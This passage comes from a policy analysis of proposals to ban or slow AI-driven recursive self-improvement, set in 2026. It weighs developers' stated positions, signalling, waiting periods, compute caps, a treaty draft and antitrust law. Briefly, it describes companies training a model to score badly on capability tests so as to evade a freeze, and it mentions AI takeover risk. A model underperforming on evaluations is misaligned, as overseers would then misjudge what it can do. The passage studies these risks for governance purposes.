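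Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed four days after Amodei's essay. He argued in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) that every lab already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely. He said Meta had held back an AI agent for several months and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". But he also urged labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. A company that follows that advice would lose little from a ban on using AI to develop successor models, so Meta might object less to a narrow ban than to a general slowdown.

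*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible.

Amodei is much closer to favouring a ban on one specific practice. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reprints a passage in which he calls it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company" to have AI models repeatedly build their successors without human intervention or understanding. But the proposed remedy is only a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

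So what Amodei rejects, a halt to all AI development, is broader than a ban on AI-driven successor development. What he warns against, full autonomy, is narrower, because the ban would also cover AI that does the work while humans only approve it. His support for pacing is not support for a ban, and his rejection of a pause doesn't settle what he would say to one. The other developers are harder still to place:

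| Developer | Slower pace | Rules that bind rivals | Ban on AI-driven successor development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, and has delayed one model | Yes, by law at home and later by agreement abroad | Opposes full autonomy, but proposes a speed limit |
| OpenAI | Yes, without stopping | Yes, through national requirements and an international body | No clear position |
| Google DeepMind | Agrees with the direction | No terms given | No clear position |
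| SpaceXAI | Agrees with Amodei | No terms given | No clear position |
| Meta | Each lab should set its own | No | No clear position, but advises against racing towards it |

The researchers who would have to work under a ban are divided too. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They split over whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, but almost all favoured measures to make developers more transparent. Many people who fear RSI may therefore not support prohibiting it. The sample is small, and the interviews took place almost a year before the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed some minds.

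### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that has no consequences for the speaker and doesn't commit them to anything. A costly signal is an action with a large enough downside that someone would take it only if they meant it. If one baker tells the other that she would love to have Sundays off, that is cheap talk, but laying off her Sunday staff would be a costly signal.

An action separates sincere developers from pretenders only if a sincere developer would lose less by taking it than it gains from being believed, while a pretender would lose more than it gains. For an AI company, the gain might be goodwill from regulators or a rival that eases off. If both would find the action worth taking, observers learn nothing when they see it.

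Cheap talk can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because trusting the rival doesn't change a developer's best choice. It should help more in a stag hunt, but even there a developer has a reason to mislead. In a game where one run does damage of 3/2 and a second adds 3/4, a developer that has already decided to run RSI gets −1/2 if its rival holds back and −5/4 if the rival runs it too. It therefore wants its rival to hold back, and will promise to hold back itself whatever it plans to do.

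A conditional offer is even easier to make. A developer that promises to stop once others verifiably stop can repeat the promise for years without acting on it, as long as nobody builds a way to verify that. Anthropic says it is helping to build ways to do so, which would make its own offer easier to test.

Anthropic has also acted without waiting for its rivals. In the November essay, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, though no incident had prompted the delay.

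Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period after it trains any model that advances the frontier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of the company's capabilities work, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the delay and put what they learn into the model they start training in January. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is a little low.

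The waiting period is probably the greater burden, even though it is shorter. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from very uncertain distributions. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. Häggström supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach the most dangerous level, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

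By the test above, neither measure separates a sincere developer from one that is pretending very well. A company that cared only about its reputation might give up a few days or weeks of progress to look responsible before Congress writes new rules. The staff transfers may be the strongest signal, because senior researchers are scarce and their absence slows capabilities work every week, but Anthropic could move them back.

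Outsiders also can't tell what a developer would have done without a pause. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have used the computers for later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could find out if they saw the training schedule from before the decision.

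Even if the signals are entirely sincere, they show only that Anthropic wants a somewhat slower pace and will make a small sacrifice for it on its own. They don't show that it would make the much larger sacrifice of giving up AI-driven successor development for as long as a ban lasted.

Anthropic's rivals have given only weak evidence that restraint by one developer brings restraint by others. OpenAI promised to match the embedded evaluators within hours of Amodei's September essay, and Altman said the company need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). A White House accord has since recommended similar steps. But evaluators slow a developer only a little. OpenAI's more demanding step, pausing training in the summer, was a response to its own accident. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind's chief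 credited recursive self-improvement for the lab's recent gains.

### Why leaders and followers value a freeze differently

A freeze on all frontier development keeps the ranking as it is, so the leader keeps its customers and followers lose their chance to overtake it. Leaders would therefore probably favor a freeze and followers resist it.

A ban on only AI-driven successor development could reverse this. The leader has the best model, which probably makes the best AI researcher, so under RSI the leader may pull further ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is three months ahead, measured at the pace of progress a few years ago. If RSI lets the leader move at three times that pace and the follower at twice, the gap after a year is 15 months. If a ban holds both to one and a half times the old pace, the gap stays at three months, and the follower may narrow it by copying the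 leader's methods. A follower that understands its position might therefore want this ban more than the leader does.

A follower would not want the ban if it expected to overtake the leader by running RSI on more computing power, or if it thought the leader would be the more cautious of the two. Followers that count only profits also have less to lose from a disaster, because their businesses are worth less.

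A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival may prefer a safety standard to a ban that applies to both. Suppose that the damage from each company's run adds up, and that a company expects its own run to do damage of 0.2 and its rival's to do 0.9, because it thinks the rival is reckless. In units of the benefit from running RSI, the company expects −0.1 if both run it and 0 if neither does, so it prefers a ban to the race. But it would get 0.8 if a rule stopped only the rival, so it would rather have a safety standard that it expects to meet and the rival to fail. The company may honestly believe that its own run is less dangerous, but the rival may believe the opposite.

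Something like this may explain Anthropic's position. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds the most powerful AI and 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone looks worse to that company than continuing, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrifying. Whether it would accept a ban depends on whether it thinks the ban will last long enough to raise the 80%. An unreliable ban could leave it with the 60% chance.

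The difference between leader and follower also applies to countries. Amodei wrote in September that pacing among democracies is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's. In November, he estimated that Chinese models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. On this reasoning, if American developers slowed down by more than that in total, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. A ban with no end date would eventually use up the lead, so his argument implies that he could accept one only if it included China. Berkowitz notes that nobody in China is having the same sort of "we'd-better-stop moment".

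### The charge that slowdowns serve the companies that ask for them

On the day Amodei's September essay appeared, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape the rules that govern it for its own benefit. Sacks thinks that product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from their products, should discipline AI developers (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

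Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

A ban could benefit the companies that ask for it. Evaluators, audits and secure facilities cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they are a greater burden on newcomers. A general freeze protects whoever is ahead. An antitrust exemption that lets rivals agree on safety could also make it easier for them to agree on prices.

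Frightening predictions can also be good advertising, since a company that says its AI may soon design its own successors is implying that its AI is very good. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's June call came a week after the company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and that it had recently become the most valuable AI lab at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also drew attention to the timing, so the suspicion has reached China, where a joint ban would need support.

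The share-sale theory fits the events of June better than later ones. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, too late to help sell them. Neither fact rules out a commercial motive, but a company that wanted only to excite investors would be unlikely to announce that its next product was late.

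The details of Anthropic's proposals are better evidence against capture. A company seeking protection would usually ask for a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei instead proposes that states could go further than the federal rules in most areas, and that a company that complied with the federal rules could still be liable for harm (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But Anthropic loses nothing if Congress ignores its proposals, and a large company can afford stricter rules more easily than a small one.

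Liability alone is a weak substitute for a ban. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to care about damage beyond that amount. After a disaster on the scale Amodei describes, there might be no working court to sue in. Liability is more useful for smaller harms, so there is good reason to keep it alongside a ban.

The companies' motives matter less to someone designing a ban than they might seem to. If the leading developers would profit from a rule, they have a reason to obey it, which makes their professed support more believable. The danger is in what they would ask for in return, and in how trailing developers would react to a rule drafted by their strongest competitor. A designer can reduce both problems by having someone other than the companies define the prohibited act and by keeping any antitrust exemption no wider than the ban.

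Sacks's dare is also a poor test of sincerity. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that sincerely prefers joint restraint will refuse to stop alone, and so will one that is only pretending. A conditional signature would reveal more. Each developer would sign a text that names the prohibited act and the penalties, and that takes effect only when every rival on an agreed list has signed. A sincere developer would risk nothing, because it could keep racing until the others joined, while one that secretly preferred the race would risk being bound by a ban it had only pretended to want. Competition law might prevent the companies from arranging this among themselves, but a government could collect the signatures. None of the statements that developers made between June and November 2026 is a commitment of this kind.

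## Choose a prohibited act that rivals can observe

A conditional signature needs a text that names what developers may not do. The prohibited act should be close enough to the danger that banning it removes most of the reason to race. Rivals must also be able to tell whether anyone has done it, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that can hide a breakaway for long enough does better by cheating. These requirements conflict because almost nothing changes outside a company when AI takes over the design of its successor. Outsiders can see data centres and chip purchases fairly easily, but can tell little from them about whether people or AI are doing the research.

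Four restrictions are often proposed: a ban on AI building its successor without human direction, a waiting period, a cap on computing power, and a ban on certain research. Each can be judged by what a rival or an auditor could observe. A rival has only public signs and whatever its own intelligence-gathering turns up, while an auditor works inside the company and reports to the other developers.

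### No successor built without human direction

The narrowest ban would forbid only full autonomy, in which AI builds its successor without any human step. Models cannot do that yet, though Amodei thinks they may be able to soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

A rival could observe almost nothing about whether humans or AI chose the experiments behind a model, because the chips, the power bill and the finished model look the same either way. An auditor with good records could learn more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes, for other purposes, a logging scheme in which the entry for each research job would identify the AI agent that started it, if one did. The auditor could then add up the computing power used by jobs that no human started.

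A company could defeat that check by having a person approve every job. Suppose 50 researchers approve 20,000 experiments a week that AI agents have designed. If they spend a 40-hour week doing nothing else, they can give each experiment six minutes. Whether six minutes counts as direction is a matter of opinion, so the approvals would give rivals little reassurance.

Observers disagree about where the industry stands. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) places it in a middle stage in which AI does most of the work while humans supervise. METR's evidence on Anthropic better fits a stage in which AI assists humans. Competitors who distrust each other are unlikely to agree if people who follow the field closely can't.

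Even with perfect inspection, a ban on full automation would allow most of the race to continue. As a rough illustration, suppose AI does 90% of research work in negligible time and humans do the rest, so that researchers get ten times as much done. On Cotra's assumptions, methods then improve about 3.2 times as fast as before and overall progress is about 2.1 times as fast, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic today. If humans do only 1% of the work, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. That is probably too high, because good ideas get harder to find, but the developer would be moving much faster than anyone does now without breaking the rule.

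Such a ban would also give developers a new reason to race to automate as much of their research as it allowed. A company that had automated 99% of its research could break the ban by removing the last human step, perhaps within days. Its rivals would know this and would want to be equally close to full automation in case the ban collapsed.

### A waiting period

Amodei's proposed legislation would restrict when a model may help build its successors, not how much it may help. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule would cover only work that enhances capabilities, so safety researchers could presumably use the new model from the first day. Parekh notes that Anthropic's own 14-day version explicitly exempts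 safety research.

Rivals can check dates more easily than degrees of human involvement. The waiting period also covers ordinary AI assistance, so it starts to restrict developers long before full automation.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how developers could put a waiting period into practice. A developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at one point in its training. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and files it with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after that, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The rule covers a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage, the auditor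 could release a named checkpoint early.

The fingerprint proves that certain weights existed on a certain date, but not that nobody was using them in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors cannot check even a delay on internal use without an account of where the company's computing power goes, because the company could do the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors.

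During the wait, a rival could still lawfully continue its research with the previous model and, under annawang's scheme, keep training the new one. annawang considered blocking the next round of training as well, but decided against it because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and improved methods would accumulate during the delay, allowing a larger jump afterwards.

The rule would leave another gap if it restricted only the developer's own use of its model, because a competitor could rent the model as soon as it went on sale and use it for the research its maker had to postpone. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes internal-only delays from uniform ones, which also apply to outside use. To relieve race pressure, a waiting period would probably have to be uniform, at least among the companies it covers.

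### Why 60 days buys only about four months

Amodei wrote in September of gaining an extra year or two. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the proposed wait would gain much less. Gould and Bostock added the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI takeoff, the phase in which AI speeds up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37.

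The delay is short because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would let them work 25% faster than the previous one. The work they do during a 60-day wait would have taken 48 days with the new model, so they lose 12 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 30 days. The total delay depends on how many models have to wait and how much better each one is than the last.

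A waiting period has the most effect when progress is fastest, which is also when it is most useful. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, points out that this has a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have little reason to object to a rule they expect to slow almost nothing.

In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait produces about 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait produces about 2.1. If the second ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The ratio falls between 14 and 60 days, so the true figure is probably higher. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a longer wait, with companies using only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

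All these numbers depend heavily on one model of takeoff. Lifland gets similar results, estimating that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. But these estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they don't independently confirm the others. They are also medians of wide distributions, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027.

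ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much a single assumption can matter. This variant of the AI Futures model has AI improve much more slowly at one hard-to-measure skill, judging whether a result that looks good in tests will be valuable in real use. AI that outperforms top experts then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month difference is almost five times the delay that Gould and Bostock calculate for a 60-day wait. If ronbodkin is right, there is more time than they assume, but a waiting period probably adds less to it, because each new model does less to speed up research.

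Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives another reason to expect a smaller effect. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this extra computing power lowers AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to below half. If so, withholding the newest AI would slow developers less than METR's figure suggests, and limiting computing power would slow them more.

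### A cap on computing power

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, compares ways of slowing development in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). Leicht writes that limits on inputs such as computing power are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they also seem fairly easy to game. Much depends on whether the cap applies to a company's research as a whole or to each training run.

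Dean and Larsen favour a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 66% to 20% and then uses 51% of its computing power to serve customers, which earns money. In the accompanying blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. That is nearly three times the delay Gould and Bostock find for a 60-day wait, though the two figures measure delays to different events. Larsen and Dean expect that even a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

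A rival can estimate how many chips a competitor owns but not how the competitor divides them between research and customers, so this cap on research compute also needs an auditor. Auditing is difficult because capabilities research has no clear boundary. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they concede that edge cases remain.

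The AI Futures Project proposes a way around part of this problem. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this allocation for capabilities research would be using its own computing power to benefit every competitor as well as itself. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the work had been published, which is much easier than deciding what it was for. However, researchers might keep the company's best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

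Under either arrangement, a developer could lawfully let AI run its entire capabilities programme, as long as the programme stayed within its allocation. The cap would slow AI-driven successor development without prohibiting any of it. elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as delays, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them, because the cap slows development immediately and the delay brings longer-term benefits.

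### MIRI's combination of a cap and a research ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that limits the size of each training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with thresholds measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training:

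- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring.
- Training below 10²² FLOP would need neither.

The treaty's upper threshold is low enough to ban new training runs on the scale of those behind some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would let people continue using existing models.

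Large-scale training is much easier to observe than a research programme, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft would allow concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so together they would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach the lower one of 10²² FLOP. The chip limit is therefore a strong barrier to a secret run above the upper threshold, but a weak barrier to one just above the lower threshold.

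A cap on the size of training runs would not slow the improvement of methods, which is where AI researchers help most. By Cotra's accounting, if training compute stopped growing but methods improved three times as fast as before, overall progress would still be 1.5 times as fast as before. A cap as low as MIRI's would first push developers back to smaller runs, but better methods would eventually make up the difference. Scher and colleagues likewise expect models trained at the upper threshold to become more capable over time, potentially much more.

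The draft would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The second category might include ways of training a model across many small, scattered sites. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

On its own, a research ban would be the hardest of the four candidates to observe, because developing an idea requires no special building and researchers can take what they know to another employer or country. But testing an idea at scale takes chips, which inspectors would monitor under the treaty, so the chip controls make the ban easier to check. The ban also stops better methods from gradually undoing the cap.

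If the monitoring worked, the treaty would end nearly all of the race, but it would do so by stopping far more than AI-driven successor development. Research done entirely by humans would also be illegal if it advanced AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

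| Prohibited act | What outsiders could observe | What a rival could still do lawfully | How much of the race is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI building its successor without human direction | Rivals, almost nothing; auditors, who started each job | Automate nearly all research and have people approve it | Most of it |
| Using a new model for AI research before a waiting period ends | Filing dates, and with an auditor, which model did the work | Use the previous model, and perhaps continue training the new one | Most of it, at a slower pace |
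| Exceeding a cap on computing power | Chips and data centres; auditors, how a company uses them | Let AI run all the research that fits under the cap | Improving methods |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence | Little, unless inspectors also monitor chips | Use existing models and do permitted research | Little, if enforcement works |

### What campaigners have asked for

Campaigners have mostly demanded limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI) without saying where the limits would lie. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, endorsed a call by Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, for countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until research has made it safe. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published the piece on September 28, 2026, in response to a joint statement by heads of state on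 controlling frontier AI. Brakel also called for investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and said governments must not shield AI companies from liability.

Brakel's press statement would have little effect as a legal text. It calls on governments to put pressure on companies, and "limit" could mean anything from a two-week wait to a complete halt, so a company could comply by pointing to almost any internal rule. A press statement doesn't need to settle definitions, but a legislature that copied the wording would leave rivals unsure what they had agreed to.

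Another petition, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. This prohibits an outcome rather than an act. No inspector today can tell whether a training run will lead to superintelligence, so a developer could deny working towards it until it was too late for the ban to matter.

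Leicht expects politicians to act on the pace of AI eventually. If nobody has prepared a better option by then, Leicht predicts they will choose something blunt, such as shutting down a lab or telling chief executives that "RSI is now banned". Each company would then interpret the ban for itself, and the company with the most permissive interpretation would set the pace for everyone.

### What an earlier line costs

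A ban on full automation would be the easiest for developers to accept because it wouldn't restrict anything they do today. But it would reassure them least, since each would still have to keep up with rivals that were automating every step but the last.

A line drawn at today's AI assistance would achieve much more, but developers would also lose much more. If Anthropic gave up all AI help, its pace would fall by about two fifths, on the earlier reading of METR's figures. A developer that accepted this slowdown would want strong proof that its rivals had accepted it too, and the company that uses AI best would lose the most. MIRI's line would go further and stop the next generation of models altogether, the kind of halt that Amodei rejects.

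A freeze on the models that companies may use for AI research is a promising compromise. elifland and romeo describe it as picking a capability level above which no model may do this work. If the law set the level at the best models in use on the day it took effect, developers would keep the help they already have and forgo the larger gains they expect from better models. They would also have much less reason to race to build a model that could take over the research, since nobody could lawfully use one for that. An auditor would mostly have to check which model did the work, which a log can record, and would have less need to judge whether a person was really in charge.

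Companies could evade a freeze by training a model to score badly on the tests that decide whether it is above the permitted level. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for instance by training the model further on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability emerged. Developers could also get more out of a permitted model by running many copies with better tools, so the regulator might have to lower the level over time. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as AI research, which the AI Futures Project considers doable with some iteration.

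Developers have not offered to accept a freeze, but Amodei's 60-day waiting period is closer to one than it appears. The agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and a wait longer than a model's useful life amounts to a freeze. A designer who can't get developers to agree to a freeze could therefore start with the waiting period, and make sure that the law sets no upper limit on its length and lets someone other than the companies decide it.

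## Bind enough developers by lawful means

A freeze on the models that may do AI research reassures a developer only if its rivals have to obey it too. It has to bind every developer that could overtake the others by running recursive self-improvement (RSI) while they held back, but it need not bind everyone who trains AI models.

In late 2026, the developers that a ban would need to bind certainly include the leading American companies and probably the leading Chinese ones. Whether they include start-ups depends on how quickly start-ups could grow once their larger competitors had stopped.

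Developers could sign a pact with one another or make voluntary promises to a government. One government could pass a statute, or several could reach an international agreement. These options cover different developers, and only some allow anyone to punish a developer that breaks the ban.

### Why a pact between companies may be illegal

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why the companies' lawyers might advise against a pact. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification, and the standard examples include agreements to limit output. In a joint pause, competitors agree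 to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could condemn it without considering the safety argument.

The two bakers would face the same problem if they privately agreed to close on Sundays, because a customer could accuse them of conspiring to cut output. A town rule requiring Sunday closing would affect customers the same way but be lawful.

Felstead writes about a pause, whereas a ban on AI-built successors would restrict how companies build models but not how many they release. That difference may give their lawyers a better argument that courts should apply the rule of reason. But the companies would be adopting the ban to slow one another down, and several of their chief executives have publicly said that they want slower progress.

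Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company could spend years in litigation finding out. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to, and a company that lost could owe triple damages.

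The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pact. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting set safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but rivals can't rely on it to stop. A formal agreement to stop carries the most risk. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

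This problem is hard to design around. Rivals can rely on a pact that includes verification and penalties for defection, but Felstead points out that a prosecutor would use those same terms as evidence of an unlawful agreement.

Felstead sees two ways to reduce the risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal competition law, have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could use that guidance to explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. That would help, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Congress could also require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. This would remove most of the risk, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

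Under the US Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors may jointly petition the government even for laws that would restrict competition. Developers that wanted a binding ban would therefore be legally safer proposing it to Congress than agreeing to it among themselves.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title does not refer to AI far beyond human ability. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of oversight:

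- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above.

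The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirement or penalty, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to turn it into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord's reference to future laws vague. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

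Making the accord legally binding would not ban AI-built successor models, because none of its four layers limits how much of the work on a successor may be done by AI. A company could have AI do all its research and still comply, as long as its auditors found the controls satisfactory.

The accord has some value for designing a ban. All five leading American developers signed it, including Meta, which had rejected a coordinated slowdown less than two weeks earlier. The signatories also accepted outside auditors in principle, and a ban would need them. But the accord can't change competition law, so if the companies used their regular meetings to agree on a slower pace, they would face the same legal risk as with a private pact.

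### A national statute

An act of Congress could bind all five companies without exposing them to antitrust lawsuits, and it could punish cheating. It would also cover companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement.

The main weakness of a national law is that it does not bind developers in other countries. A country can pressure foreign developers by closing its market to them. Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, calls in *Statement* for every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Exclusion would hurt a company with many customers abroad, but one that earned its money at home or had its government's support could ignore it.

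A statute would therefore free American developers from fear of each other but not from fear of Chinese developers. How much that matters depends on how long a leading country could hold back before a rival caught up.

### How long a leader could hold back alone

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies this by modelling the period in which AI takes over its own development, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers divide their computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. More capable models speed up research, and safety research lowers the danger at every later stage. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe for the leader.

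A second country is six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leading developer. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes more than six months to catch up.

In a simplified version with constant research speeds, suppose the follower is 100 points behind on some scale of capability. Its own research gains 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 16.7 points a month, so a 100-point gap is a six-month lead. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, adding only 2.7 points a month when the gap is 20 points. The follower therefore takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, twice the original lead.

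In Gan's full model, the follower also takes 12 months to catch up and draws about 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Nobody has measured diffusion's share. Gan assumed a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and calculated the share that would make them consistent. If the follower still took 12 months, the simplified version would put the share at 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

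A leader could also slow down without halting. In the model, it keeps its lead if it spends about 0.9% of its computing power on making models more capable, because the follower's research is so slow. But at that pace the overall chance of catastrophe is still 72%, and most of that risk comes from the follower.

Some domestic safety rules make matters worse. A government could set a ceiling on monthly risk and slow developers whenever they reached it, or it could require them to do research with models that are some months old, which is close to Amodei's waiting period. For the leading country alone, the ceiling lowers the chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older-models rule lowers it to 68%. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe when the follower keeps racing.

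| What the leading country does | If danger ends when the first country finishes | If both countries run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Sets a ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Spends 5% of computing power on capabilities and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
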